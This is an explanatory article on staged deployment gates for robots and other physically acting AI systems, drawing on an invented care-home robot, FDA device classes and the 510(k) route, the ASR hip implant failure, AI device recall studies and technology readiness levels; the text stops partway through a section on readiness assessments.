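# Staged deployment gates for robots and other physically acting AI agents

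## What a staged deployment gate is

A staged deployment gate is a decision point at which the people responsible for a robot, driverless car or other AI-run machine must show agreed evidence before the machine gets more freedom, more sites or closer contact with people. Between gates, the machine works under fixed limits. Gates exist because nobody can learn everything about such a machine in a laboratory, and releasing it without limits to learn the rest can hurt someone. Its makers and users therefore expand its use a little at a time, on terms they set beforehand, and decide after each stage whether to expand it further.

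A physically acting AI agent is a machine whose movements are chosen at least partly by a learned model. The term covers driverless cars, humanoid robots and warehouse robots that pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin, but not a welding arm that repeats one programmed path. Much of the literature uses "embodied AI" or "physical AI" for roughly the same thing. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) uses the second term for systems that sense and model the physical world and act on it in a continuous feedback loop.

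### The terms, applied to one robot

An invented example helps define the terms. Suppose a manufacturer offers a care home a two-armed robot on wheels. The robot fetches meal trays from the kitchen, brings clean linen to the rooms and takes dirty linen away. It works among frail residents, some of whom are unsteady on their feet and some of whom have dementia. A knock that would bruise a nurse could break a resident's hip. The manufacturer sends the robot a new version of its software every month.

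A stage is a period of use with fixed limits on where the machine works, what it may do and who is near it. In one stage, this robot might carry only linen, in the laundry and the service corridor, with only staff around. In a later stage, it might carry trays in the dining room at lunch. The gate is the decision whether to move from one stage to the next, based on stated evidence and a stated threshold, and made by a named person or group. A project plan entry such as "dining room from March" is not a gate, because the robot would move to the dining room regardless of what happened in February.

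The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the decider has approved the machine (the car industry says "operational design domain"). In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando describes a hospital delivery robot that is inside its map but outside its limits because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey led by Xinyu Yang and Tianxing Chen, rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad and calls for a boundary that names the tools, loads, kinds of object, forms of contact, supervision and distance from people.

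Authority is what the machine may do without a person's approval, including its permitted speed, force, tools and tasks. The care-home robot might be allowed to carry soup but not to hand over a tablet, though its grippers could do both. In *ARC*, a governance proposal from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) give the example of a resident who asks a robot for insulin. They say the robot should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange, without distressing the resident. A single "autonomy level" hides most of these details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that one laboratory system may design new experiments yet need a person to move the materials, while another runs day and night but only follows a fixed protocol.

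Exposure is the amount of operation in which the machine could harm people, counted in hours, miles or tasks. An hour in an empty laundry adds almost no exposure compared with an hour in the dining room. As exposure grows, even a small error rate produces many errors. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which results in 100 mistakes a day.

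A human fallback is a person whom the plan expects to notice a failure and take over in time. Most of the difficulty is in doing so in time. An emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it. For that reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns fast events such as collisions and loss of balance to automatic protection. A nurse two rooms away is a reasonable fallback for a robot stuck in a doorway, but she can't arrive in time to catch a tipping cup of tea.

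### What chooses the movements

The model inside this robot would probably be a vision-language-action model, a learned model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version controlling a humanoid robot. Asked to put the watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

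Developers train a model to produce those steps instead of programming them one by one. As Kadam and Parsa explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers start with a model that has learned from web images and text what things look like and what people call them. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by human operators, until it produces motor commands. The result is a policy π(A | o), where o is the current observation (camera images, the instruction, and the robot's sense of its own position) and A is a short block of movements to carry out next. The cycle then repeats. Most of these models use only the current observation and keep no record of earlier ones.

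No line of code specifies what the robot will do when a resident grabs the tray. Its response depends on billions of learned numbers, so an assessor judging a gate has to find out by testing. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) is a white paper from a panel at the SAE World Congress, an engineering conference. It describes a tradeoff in which models that go straight from sensing to action compute more efficiently but need more validation after development, because people find them harder to interpret.

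### Why a successful demonstration does not justify release

A demonstration shows that the robot did the task, once or a hundred times, in conditions its makers chose. Small changes to those conditions can greatly reduce its success rate. Kadam and Parsa review a stress test built on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which developers most often report scores. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on the standard version and 0% once the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In a separate test, changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. These are simulations of particular models, and later ones may well do better, but the results show that a model can score above 90% on a standard test and still fail completely when conditions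 change slightly.

Such changes are common in real buildings. Li and colleagues list lighting, sensor placement, maintenance habits and user behaviour among the differences that expose weaknesses after a good laboratory result. Their panel treated readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a working prototype.

A company can release ordinary software early and patch problems later, but a patch can't undo a physical injury. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that AI systems acting in the physical world can do immediate and sometimes irreversible physical damage. The cause can be a mundane error, such as a humanoid robot failing to reason that a full glass of milk should not go on a tilted table.

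A stop button is enough for most machinery, because a protective stop cuts the power and the machine coasts or brakes to a harmless standstill. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why this doesn't work for a walking robot, which falls over without power. Its safe state is standing upright, which requires its own balancing software to keep working. Engineers at Siemens built a work cell around a small humanoid, with a light curtain to detect intruders and a safety-rated controller to order the stop. Existing standards let them assess everything up to the moment the order left the controller, but they could not certify how the robot responded to it.

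The care-home robot has wheels, so it doesn't have that problem, but its load can still make stopping unsafe. A robot that freezes while holding a pot of hot tea above someone's lap could still scald them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists slow retreat, setting the object down and reduced force as responses that may be better than halting. Evidence for a gate therefore has to cover how the robot stops as well as how it works.

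A demonstration is evidence about the software a robot was running at the time, which a monthly update may change. Retraining a model on new data can erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RECALL* (2026) reports an experiment in which vision-language-action models were retrained on recordings of robots recovering from mistakes. The best model trained only on the new recordings succeeded in 56.4% of attempts at the tasks it was supposed to retain, compared with 95.6% for the corresponding model trained on old and new data together. It also did worse on the new tasks, succeeding in 0.4% of attempts compared with 49.2%. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also reports severe forgetting when developers simply train on one batch of real robot data after another.

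An update need not damage a robot's existing skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that these models retain old skills well as they learn new ones, and the RECALL result shows that mixing in old data prevents most of the loss. But a care home cannot tell from the outside which training recipe its supplier used or how well it worked. Even an update that improves tray-carrying in most homes could make it worse in one with dim corridors.

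Updates also reach many robots at once. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studied a fleet of 96 robots that pooled their experience to improve shared policies. These policies then succeeded in 93.3–99.2% of attempts on robots that had contributed no training data. A local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average during the same run, but faults took up only 1.3% of robot time because each one affected a single robot while the others kept working. A flaw in the shared policy, by contrast, would be in every robot from the day of the update, and a hundred care homes would encounter the same mistake in the same month. Doubling the fleet would double the exposure to that mistake without protecting against it.

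### Evidence of capability and evidence for deployment

Ando, a roboticist at Panasonic, uses the term "deployment evidence" for what a demonstration leaves out. Capability evidence shows that a system can do a task under stated test conditions. Deployment evidence shows that people can install, supervise, rescue and update the system at a particular site and hold someone accountable for it, and that this stays true as the site and the software change. For the care-home robot, a run of trays delivered without a spill is capability evidence. Deployment evidence includes how often staff had to free the robot, what it did on the day the lift failed, and whether last month's results still hold for this month's version.

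Some of this is easy to miss because people work around it. A robot can have few collisions on record even though an engineer restarts it several times a day or an operator keeps rewording instructions it has misunderstood. Ando argues that this work grows with the number of robots and that the next site may not have people to do it.

Success counts hide something else. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates task completion from safety and counts only trials that had both:

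safe-success rate = (trials completed with no unacceptable violation) ÷ (all trials)

If a robot delivers lunch on time by squeezing past a resident's walking frame, an ordinary tally records a success, but this one records an "unsafe success". Giving up and waiting for help is a "safe failure", which is better for the resident, though a robot that constantly does this is useless.

Ando argues against averaging the evidence scores. Safety, security, governance, control of updates and awareness of the site's limits each have a minimum score, and a high score in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Eide and Holt give a made-up assessment of a meal-delivery robot for a care facility. Its weighted average is 857, but it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750, so it gets only conditional approval with closer supervision. They distinguish capability,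 which is a property of the robot, from permission, which depends on the task, the site and the people nearby. They would therefore grant permission to one robot for one kind of task at one site.

Care robotics suggests that a system can have one kind of evidence without the other. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of AI in care, found no embodied system in sustained deployment, and the mature systems were mostly cautious monitoring tools. That result covers only the care arrangements the review examined. Eide and Holt write that Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries, so long-term use is possible for a narrow enough job. No one has yet shown on a large scale that Ando's measures predict which robots will stay in use. Ando proposes a fair test, in which the measures are wrong if systems that score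 well at the start of a pilot do not later need fewer interventions.

### Three borrowed questions

Designers of robot gates borrow from fields that have dealt with parts of this problem for decades. Technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that began at NASA, track whether a technology works in its setting, and there are proposed versions for robots. Medical device classes reflect how bad a failure would be, so a pacemaker faces more scrutiny than a bandage. Clinical trial phases limit how many people take a new drug before its risks are better understood. The drug usually goes to a small group of volunteers long before it goes to thousands of patients.

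Readiness levels, risk classes and trial phases each address a different question, and none can replace the other two. The care-home robot could reach the top of the readiness scale after a year of steady work in hospitals, but the home would still not know how badly a dropped teapot could hurt a ninety-year-old, or how many residents should meet the next version first. Putting the robot in a high-risk class would settle how seriously to treat such an accident, but a product can be in the correct class and still not work. A trial phase would limit the number of residents involved without establishing whether the grippers hold in a dim corridor. Driverless-car permits, the other main precedent, are relevant to who makes the decision and whose evidence they use.

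### The parts of a gate

Whatever it borrows, a gate needs six things. For the care-home robot's move from the laundry to the dining room they would be:

- a defined stage, saying which rooms, hours, tasks, speeds and residents the approval covers;
- required evidence, gathered on the software version that will actually run;
- a threshold, fixed before the results come in, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them;
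- a decider, by name, who has the power to refuse;
- a limit on exposure, meaning how many robots, homes and hours may accumulate before the next decision;
- a rule for going back, saying which events return the robot to the laundry.

Eide and Holt specify most of these for their meal-delivery robot. It starts under supervision. To earn more autonomy, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions caused by its own behaviour per 100 hours, and no unresolved injury or near miss. It must also score at least 98% on following a set routine when something goes wrong: secure what it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw, notify the responsible person and wait. The site operator and a named person decide. The approval limits exposure only indirectly, by covering a single robot at a single site.

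Eide and Holt propose these numbers but say they have not validated them. The numbers are stricter than they look, because a limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows only one in 400 hours. A robot that needed help twice would have to work 800 hours in total, without a third intervention, before it qualified. It can lose approval much faster. A minor injury or near miss suspends the approval automatically, and any harm to a vulnerable person, a group that includes nearly everyone the robot meets in a care home, revokes it.

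## Medical device classes as a way to sort robots by possible harm

Before anyone can judge the evidence at a gate, they have to decide how much to require. A robot that carries pillowcases needs less testing than one that lifts residents out of bed. If a care home required the same evidence for both, it would either spend months on unnecessary tests of the first robot or learn too little about the second. To deal with this problem, medical regulators have classified devices by the harm they could do for half a century. In most cases, a device's class determines what its maker must prove before selling it.

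### The American classes and their routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns medical devices to three classes under a 1976 law. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) gives toothbrushes as an example of class I (low risk) and infusion pumps, which feed drugs into the body at a set rate, as an example of class II (moderate risk). Class III is for high-risk devices and those still awaiting classification. Makers of devices in every class must follow general controls, basic duties such as registering the product and reporting injuries. Makers of class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a specific type of device and which may require a particular test or warning.

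| Route | Which devices take it | What the maker must show before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most of class I, some of class II | Nothing to FDA, though general controls still apply |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II devices that resemble one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, usually from laboratory tests |
| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent | That general or special controls can keep the risks acceptable |
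| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | That the device itself is safe and effective, normally from clinical studies |

Under the 510(k) route, the maker picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Clearance means only that FDA considers the new device no worse than its predicate. It doesn't establish how safe the predicate was, and as Ardaugh and colleagues point out, many predicates never had a proper assessment of their own.

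A successful De Novo request creates a new device type with its own special controls, which later makers can cite as a predicate, according to *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official. This can happen within a year. FDA granted a De Novo request for a surgical robot, the Dexter L6, in October 2024. *De Novo Classification Request for Dexter L6 Surgical System* (Innolitics, 2024), an online copy of the decision, lists two 510(k) entries for the same robot, dated May and September 2025.

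FDA also moves device types between routes as it gains experience with them. In June 2026 FDA said it intended to exempt more class II devices from 510(k) review. It had earlier invited comment on a petition to exempt some software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* (2025). A device type can therefore come to need less proof without changing class.

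The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. Devices in the higher classes must go through a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. It audits the maker's quality system and examines its technical evidence, and the examination becomes more thorough as the class rises.

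### One robot, three tasks

A device's class depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims for it in labels, instructions and advertising. The classifications below show how the class of the invented care-home robot could change with its intended use. They are only illustrations, since FDA has never ruled on such a machine.

If the maker sells the robot only to carry linen, FDA would probably not regard it as a medical device, because carrying linen doesn't diagnose or treat anything. The maker would then not have to give FDA any evidence, though general rules on machinery and product safety would still apply. The consultancy Johner Institute includes hospital transport systems in its survey of medical robots, but working among patients does not by itself make a robot a medical device in law.

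Suppose the maker sells the robot to recognise each resident, pick out the morning tablets and hand them over. This is part of treatment, and an error could mean an overdose or a missed heart drug, so class II is plausible. The maker might cite an automatic medicine dispenser as a predicate, but a dispenser doesn't have to tell two residents apart in poor light or notice that one has pocketed a tablet. If FDA decided that these abilities raised new safety questions, the maker would need a De Novo request. Either way, the maker would have to measure how often the robot picks the wrong person or drug, and test it with real staff and residents, including some with dementia.

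A robot that lifts residents out of bed would face the strictest requirements. Powered patient lifts are established devices, but a nurse operates them. A robot that chose its own grip and speed could break a resident's rib or drop the resident before a nurse could intervene. Agler lists errors that happen too fast for anyone to interrupt among the new risks of autonomy, and warns that a class II device may need premarket approval once its maker adds autonomous functions. The maker would probably have to run a clinical study.

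The arms, cameras and learned model could be identical in all three cases, yet the required evidence ranged from nothing to a clinical study. This fits Eide and Holt's view that permission applies to a task at a site, not to a robot in general. A robot carrying sheets can knock over a frail resident as easily as one carrying tablets, but device law applies a medical-purpose test before it sorts by harm, so the linen robot escapes review. A care home that borrows the classes should skip the purpose test and sort tasks by harm alone.

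### When an instruction sets the use

An infusion pump can do little besides deliver fluids. A robot with a vision-language-action model accepts spoken instructions, so a resident who wants to stand up and hasn't read the manual may ask it for an arm to lean on, even if the manual says the robot is only for transport.

American law handles this awkwardly. FDA judges a 510(k) device mainly by the use its maker proposes on the label. If the agency thinks people are likely to use the device in another, harmful way, it can require a warning. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) reports that the key terms, "intended use" and "indications for use", lack clear definitions even for ordinary devices, and that FDA has let applicants interpret them loosely. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed guidance on general and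 specific intended uses as "under construction".

Testing is harder too. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual method of testing a representative sample. A robot that accepts any instruction in any room has the same problem, and its outputs are movements, which adds to the difficulty.

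The paper also proposes sorting these devices on two scales, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm a wrong output could do. Oversight would increase along both. Functions that patients use directly might need tighter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise an error. On these scales, a robot that tells a nurse that a resident looks unsteady ranks well below one that takes the resident's arm. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA asked whether systems that take several steps on their own, with fewer chances for human review, need extra evaluation. These are proposals and questions,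 and the comment period closed only in October.

Two scales suit a robot better than one list of products, but they don't settle which of its functions to rate. A workable rule is to class the robot by the most harmful thing it will do when asked. If the maker wants the evidence requirements for handling linen to apply, it has to show that the robot reliably refuses to lift people, even when a resident begs or a hurried nurse insists. Otherwise, the requirements for lifting people should apply.

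### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The worst known failure of the predicate system was the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant with no software, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. FDA cleared the device, sold by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA's database and freedom-of-information requests to trace its predicates, their predicates, and so on. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 different hip-socket components.

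The problem was the use of split predicates, as Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain, since a long chain of predicates is not dangerous in itself. Using split predicates means comparing different features of one product with different earlier products. The ASR XL combined three characteristics in a way that none of its predicates had, but because each characteristic had a precedent, the device reached patients without a clinical trial.

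The metal surfaces wore against each other and shed debris. According to the medical journal BMJ, the reaction to this debris destroyed soft tissue around the joint and left some patients with long-term disability. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales, which records hip replacements and any repeat operations, reported that surgeons had redone about 13% of these hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. A modest trial could have revealed the problem, because about 26 of 200 patients would have needed a repeat operation, compared with about six normally. RAPS reported that the researchers made the same argument and noted that the high rate was evident in Australian registry data after nine months.

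A timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British media coverage, dates the Australian registry's first report of high revision rates for the ASR range to 2007, the year before the American clearance. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received some version of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences. DePuy told the BMJ that it had made the recall at the appropriate time given the information available.

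A high risk class gives little protection if the maker can still use an easier route to market. FDA had correctly put metal-on-metal hips in class III, for which Congress had always intended premarket approval. But the 1976 law temporarily let older types of class III device use the 510(k) route, and this exception lasted for decades. In 1990 Congress told FDA to set a schedule for ending it. In December 2012 FDA was still accepting 510(k) applications for 19 types of class III device, and it did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016. The European system had also let the ASR onto its market.

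### What recall counts can and cannot establish

Researchers have counted recalls because one disastrous implant doesn't prove that the 510(k) route is bad. FDA sorts recalls into classes too, but in the opposite order from devices, with class I the most serious. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 class I recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of these, 80 (71%) involved devices that had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) involved devices that had come through premarket approval, and eight (7%) involved devices exempt from review. *An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls* also found that 510(k) products made up the overwhelming majority of recalls.

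Most recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if both routes were equally good, because FDA clears thousands of products a year through 510(k) and approves only dozens of new ones through premarket approval. The counts do show that many devices with potentially lethal faults had not needed clinical proof. But counts of class I recalls miss some serious cases. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the ASR recall in class II, the middle class.

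The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) process in 2011 at FDA's request. Its committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as it rested on substantial equivalence, and advised FDA to design a replacement. FDA replied that it should keep the process but was open to improving it, and 510(k) is still the usual route fifteen years later. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, said the conclusions did not deserve serious consideration and objected to replacing a working system with an unspecified one. AdvaMed had a point that the committee had not specified a replacement, but neither AdvaMed nor FDA answered the committee's objection that comparing a device with an untested predicate cannot show that either is safe.

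Nearly all AI-enabled devices take this route. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked all 950 that FDA had listed by November 2024 against its recall database. They used FDA's public summaries to classify each device's clinical validation as a prospective trial, a test on existing patient data, or none reported. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, with a device counted again for each new recall number. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and physical hazards caused 14.

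For anyone designing a gate, the most useful finding is that makers began 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Many faults therefore emerged soon after the devices reached ordinary users, when limiting exposure would have helped most.

Recalled devices often lacked clinical validation. The study reports the share only by company type: 40% for private companies, 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones. Tinglong Dai, who led the research, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. Devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

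A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), makes that link look less certain. It followed 903 devices after authorisation and found 43 recalls, half of them within 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no effect. The two studies covered overlapping sets of devices but used different statistical models. The later study's model pulls weak effects towards zero, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

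Neither study can show that missing validation caused the recalls. A recall can also mean that a company monitors its products well. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices in the 2025 study but had 91.8% of the recalls, which Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Larger companies may also have more devices in use and more staff looking for faults. The evidence supports asking for clinical validation as a precaution, but it doesn't show how many recalls validation would prevent.

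### How surgical robots reached the market

Surgical robots are the medical devices most similar to care robots, since they also move near or inside people. FDA calls them robotically-assisted surgical devices, and its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* defines them as equipment that a surgeon uses to control and move instruments through small incisions. Under this definition, the surgeon controls every movement and is the human fallback.

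The first surgical robot to receive FDA clearance was AESOP, an arm that held the surgeon's camera. It was cleared through 510(k) as a class II device in 1993, and later robots followed its precedent. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots that received FDA clearance between 2015 and 2023, some of them new versions of older systems. All were in class II. Forty-four (90%) came through 510(k) and the other five through De Novo.

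Robots also have long predicate chains. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a robot that a surgeon steers from a console, and found 50 devices spread over 15 of FDA's product codes, which group devices by use and technology. The ancestors included freezing probes from the 1980s and a dissecting tool that FDA had filed under surgical gauze, while the robot's own code came under the regulation for "endoscope and accessories". They regard the spread of codes as evidence of predicate creep, in which small changes accumulate over a series of devices, each similar enough to the one before, until the latest barely resembles the first. Their method can flag a jump in technology, but it can't show that the jump made anything less safe.

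An earlier study, cited in the same paper, traced the older devices on which clearances for surgical robots in general were based. Only 19 of the clearances it covered (7.3%) included clinical data, and 73 (27.9%) had no supporting data. These figures come from public records, and the FDA may have seen tests that it did not publish.

More autonomous robots have tended to arrive with more evidence. Lee, Baker and colleagues sorted the 49 robots on a five-level scale:

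| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 (31%) |
| 2 | Carries out a preset task | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| 3 | Also plans the procedure for the individual patient | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| 4–5 | Acts with high or full autonomy | 0 | – |

Seven robots above level 1 are too few to establish a rule. The device class also did not change with the level. TSolution One, a level 3 robot, plans a joint replacement and cuts the bone while the surgeon watches. It reached the market in 2015 through 510(k), the same route as a camera holder.

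The levels are also open to dispute. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper on operating rooms, puts robotic bone-cutting at level 4 of its own scale, because the robot removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. If a regulator required premarket approval from level 4 up, makers would have a strong reason to argue that their robots belong at level 3. A gate can avoid this argument by describing the action, for example by stating that the robot cuts bone without a hand on the tool and that the surgeon has a certain number of seconds to stop it.

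### What a more autonomous robot would have to show

FDA has not yet settled what makers of surgical robots should submit. It published draft guidance on 24 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The 50-page draft covers delays between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). Industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements and answers about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The subject is also among FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

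FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots that act on their own or under remote control. The announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes the workshop's aim as deepening the agency's understanding of users' experience and supporting the evaluation of benefits and risks, so FDA is still working out what to ask for.

Agler's presentation gives the best indication of the position FDA may eventually take. It calls for a mitigation for each new risk that autonomy creates. Possible mitigations include laboratory and animal tests, clinical studies, validation of the algorithm, and human factors testing, which examines how people use a device. Several of the risks concern the supervising surgeon more than the robot. Surgeons may defer to a system that is wrong, or lose track of the patient's condition because they have less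 to do. The maker of a more autonomous robot would therefore have to test the surgeon and robot together, and show that the surgeon notices a bad cut in time to stop it.

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which was cleared through 510(k), moves a camera by itself to follow the surgeon's instruments. If the camera drifts, the surgeon loses the view and corrects it. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues put Maestro in the middle of three risk tiers in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper for a surgeons' society. The top tier includes anything that can start an irreversible action on its own, and they want devices in that tier to go through De Novo or premarket approval supported by randomised trials.

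Others expect the most autonomous robots to end up in class III, but Lee, Baker and colleagues warn that premarket approval takes more time and money than 510(k), which could shut out small companies and leave behind specialties with few patients. Delay can also harm patients if a robot would have worked more consistently than a tired surgeon. These are good reasons to limit the most expensive studies to irreversible actions, but they don't justify using the record of a robot that a surgeon steers as evidence for one that cuts by itself.

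### Applying the classes at a robot's gate

The principle that evidence should grow with possible harm transfers well to other robots, with two adjustments. Each function should have its own class, so that adding medicine rounds to a linen robot triggers a new decision. The class should also take account of whether someone can step in before the harm occurs. In addition, a maker should not be able to use a low class's route for a function in a high class, as DePuy could.

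Similarity transfers badly, especially to a machine whose software changes every month. Suppose, as an illustration, that the care-home robot delivers 99% of trays without a spill, and that the home accepts each new version if its rate is no more than half a percentage point below the previous one's. Every version could pass this test for two years while the rate fell to 87%:

99% − (24 × 0.5 percentage points) = 87%

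A fixed minimum prevents this. If the home required every version to reach at least 98.5%, it would catch the same decline in the second month. The FDA can approve plans for some software changes to AI devices in advance, but those plans also need a limit that does not move with each release.

Comparison with an earlier robot can still show what the maker doesn't need to test again. If the brakes, battery and load are unchanged, the old test results for the brakes and battery probably still hold. But as the ASR XL shows, proven parts can't be assumed to work safely in a new combination. A maker that puts a proven gripper and a proven control model together for the first time has to test the combined robot.

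Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest another safeguard, clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Since so many AI device recalls came in the first year, a care home could approve the robot for the dining room for six months and renew the approval only if the records of spills, falls and near misses from that period met the original threshold.

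## Technology readiness levels as a measure of maturity

A care home can use a robot's risk class to decide how much evidence to demand, but the class doesn't show how far the robot's development has progressed. Engineers usually describe that progress with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9. A technology's level depends on how closely the tested version resembles the final product and how closely the test conditions resemble real use.

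A NASA researcher devised the first version of the scale in 1974, but its seven levels were not formally defined until 1989. The scale later grew to nine levels, and the US Department of Defense began assessing the readiness of its own technologies in the 1990s. Makers of aircraft, ships, electronics and oil equipment use similar assessments. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in detail how to assign a level.

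### The nine levels and the places where testing happens

A technology is at level 1 when researchers have published its basic principles, and at level 2 when they have worked out a possible use. At level 3, laboratory experiments have shown that its most important function can work. The later levels depend on increasingly realistic tests:

| Level | What engineers test | Where | What an assessor needs to see |
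|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Parts, or a rough assembly of them | Laboratory | Results, and how the assembly differs from the planned system |
| 5 | A rough assembly joined to its supporting parts | Relevant environment | Results, problems, and how the test setting differs from real use |
| 6 | A prototype close to the final performance, weight and size | Relevant environment | Who ran the tests, how results compared with expectations, what remains to be solved |
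| 7 | A prototype | Operational environment | The same, for real conditions |
| 8 | The finished system | The full range of expected conditions | Whether it meets its requirements, and plans for any remaining problems |
| 9 | The finished system | Real missions | Reports from successful operation |

A relevant environment is a test setting that reproduces the most important and stressful aspects of real use. An operational environment must include everything the final system has to cope with. For the hypothetical care-home robot, level 4 might involve testing a gripper as it lifts cups on a workbench. Levels 5 and 6 would need a mock dining room with dim light, crowded tables, walking frames, and actors who grab at the tray. Level 7 would need a real dining room at lunchtime.

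A prototype's readiness level depends heavily on who decides which test settings count as "relevant". If no one in the mock dining room grabs at the tray, the prototype can reach level 6 without facing the situation most likely to make it fail. GAO notes that organisations define "relevant" and "operational" differently, so a care home should ask for a description of the test setting along with the readiness level. Small mismatches between simulated and real settings matter too. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on simulated 1080p images, which will fail if the real robot's camera delivers only 800 × 600 pixels.

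To move from level 6 to level 7, a prototype must work in the real setting. For a robot that works near people, this means some residents must encounter it before anyone knows whether it meets level 7. GAO accepts level 6 for spacecraft because testing in space is often impractical. Testing in a dining room is practical, but the residents there are frail. The scale requires the test but doesn't limit how many residents take part or specify how to protect them.

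### How assessors assign a level

GAO divides a readiness assessment into five steps. The first is to write a plan and choose a team, usually three to five experts who are independent of the project. The team agrees in advance on what evidence will be enough, how many tests it needs and what to do if members disagree. GAO warns against working backwards from a deadline. If the team has too little time and can't get more people, it should narrow the assessment and record that it did so.

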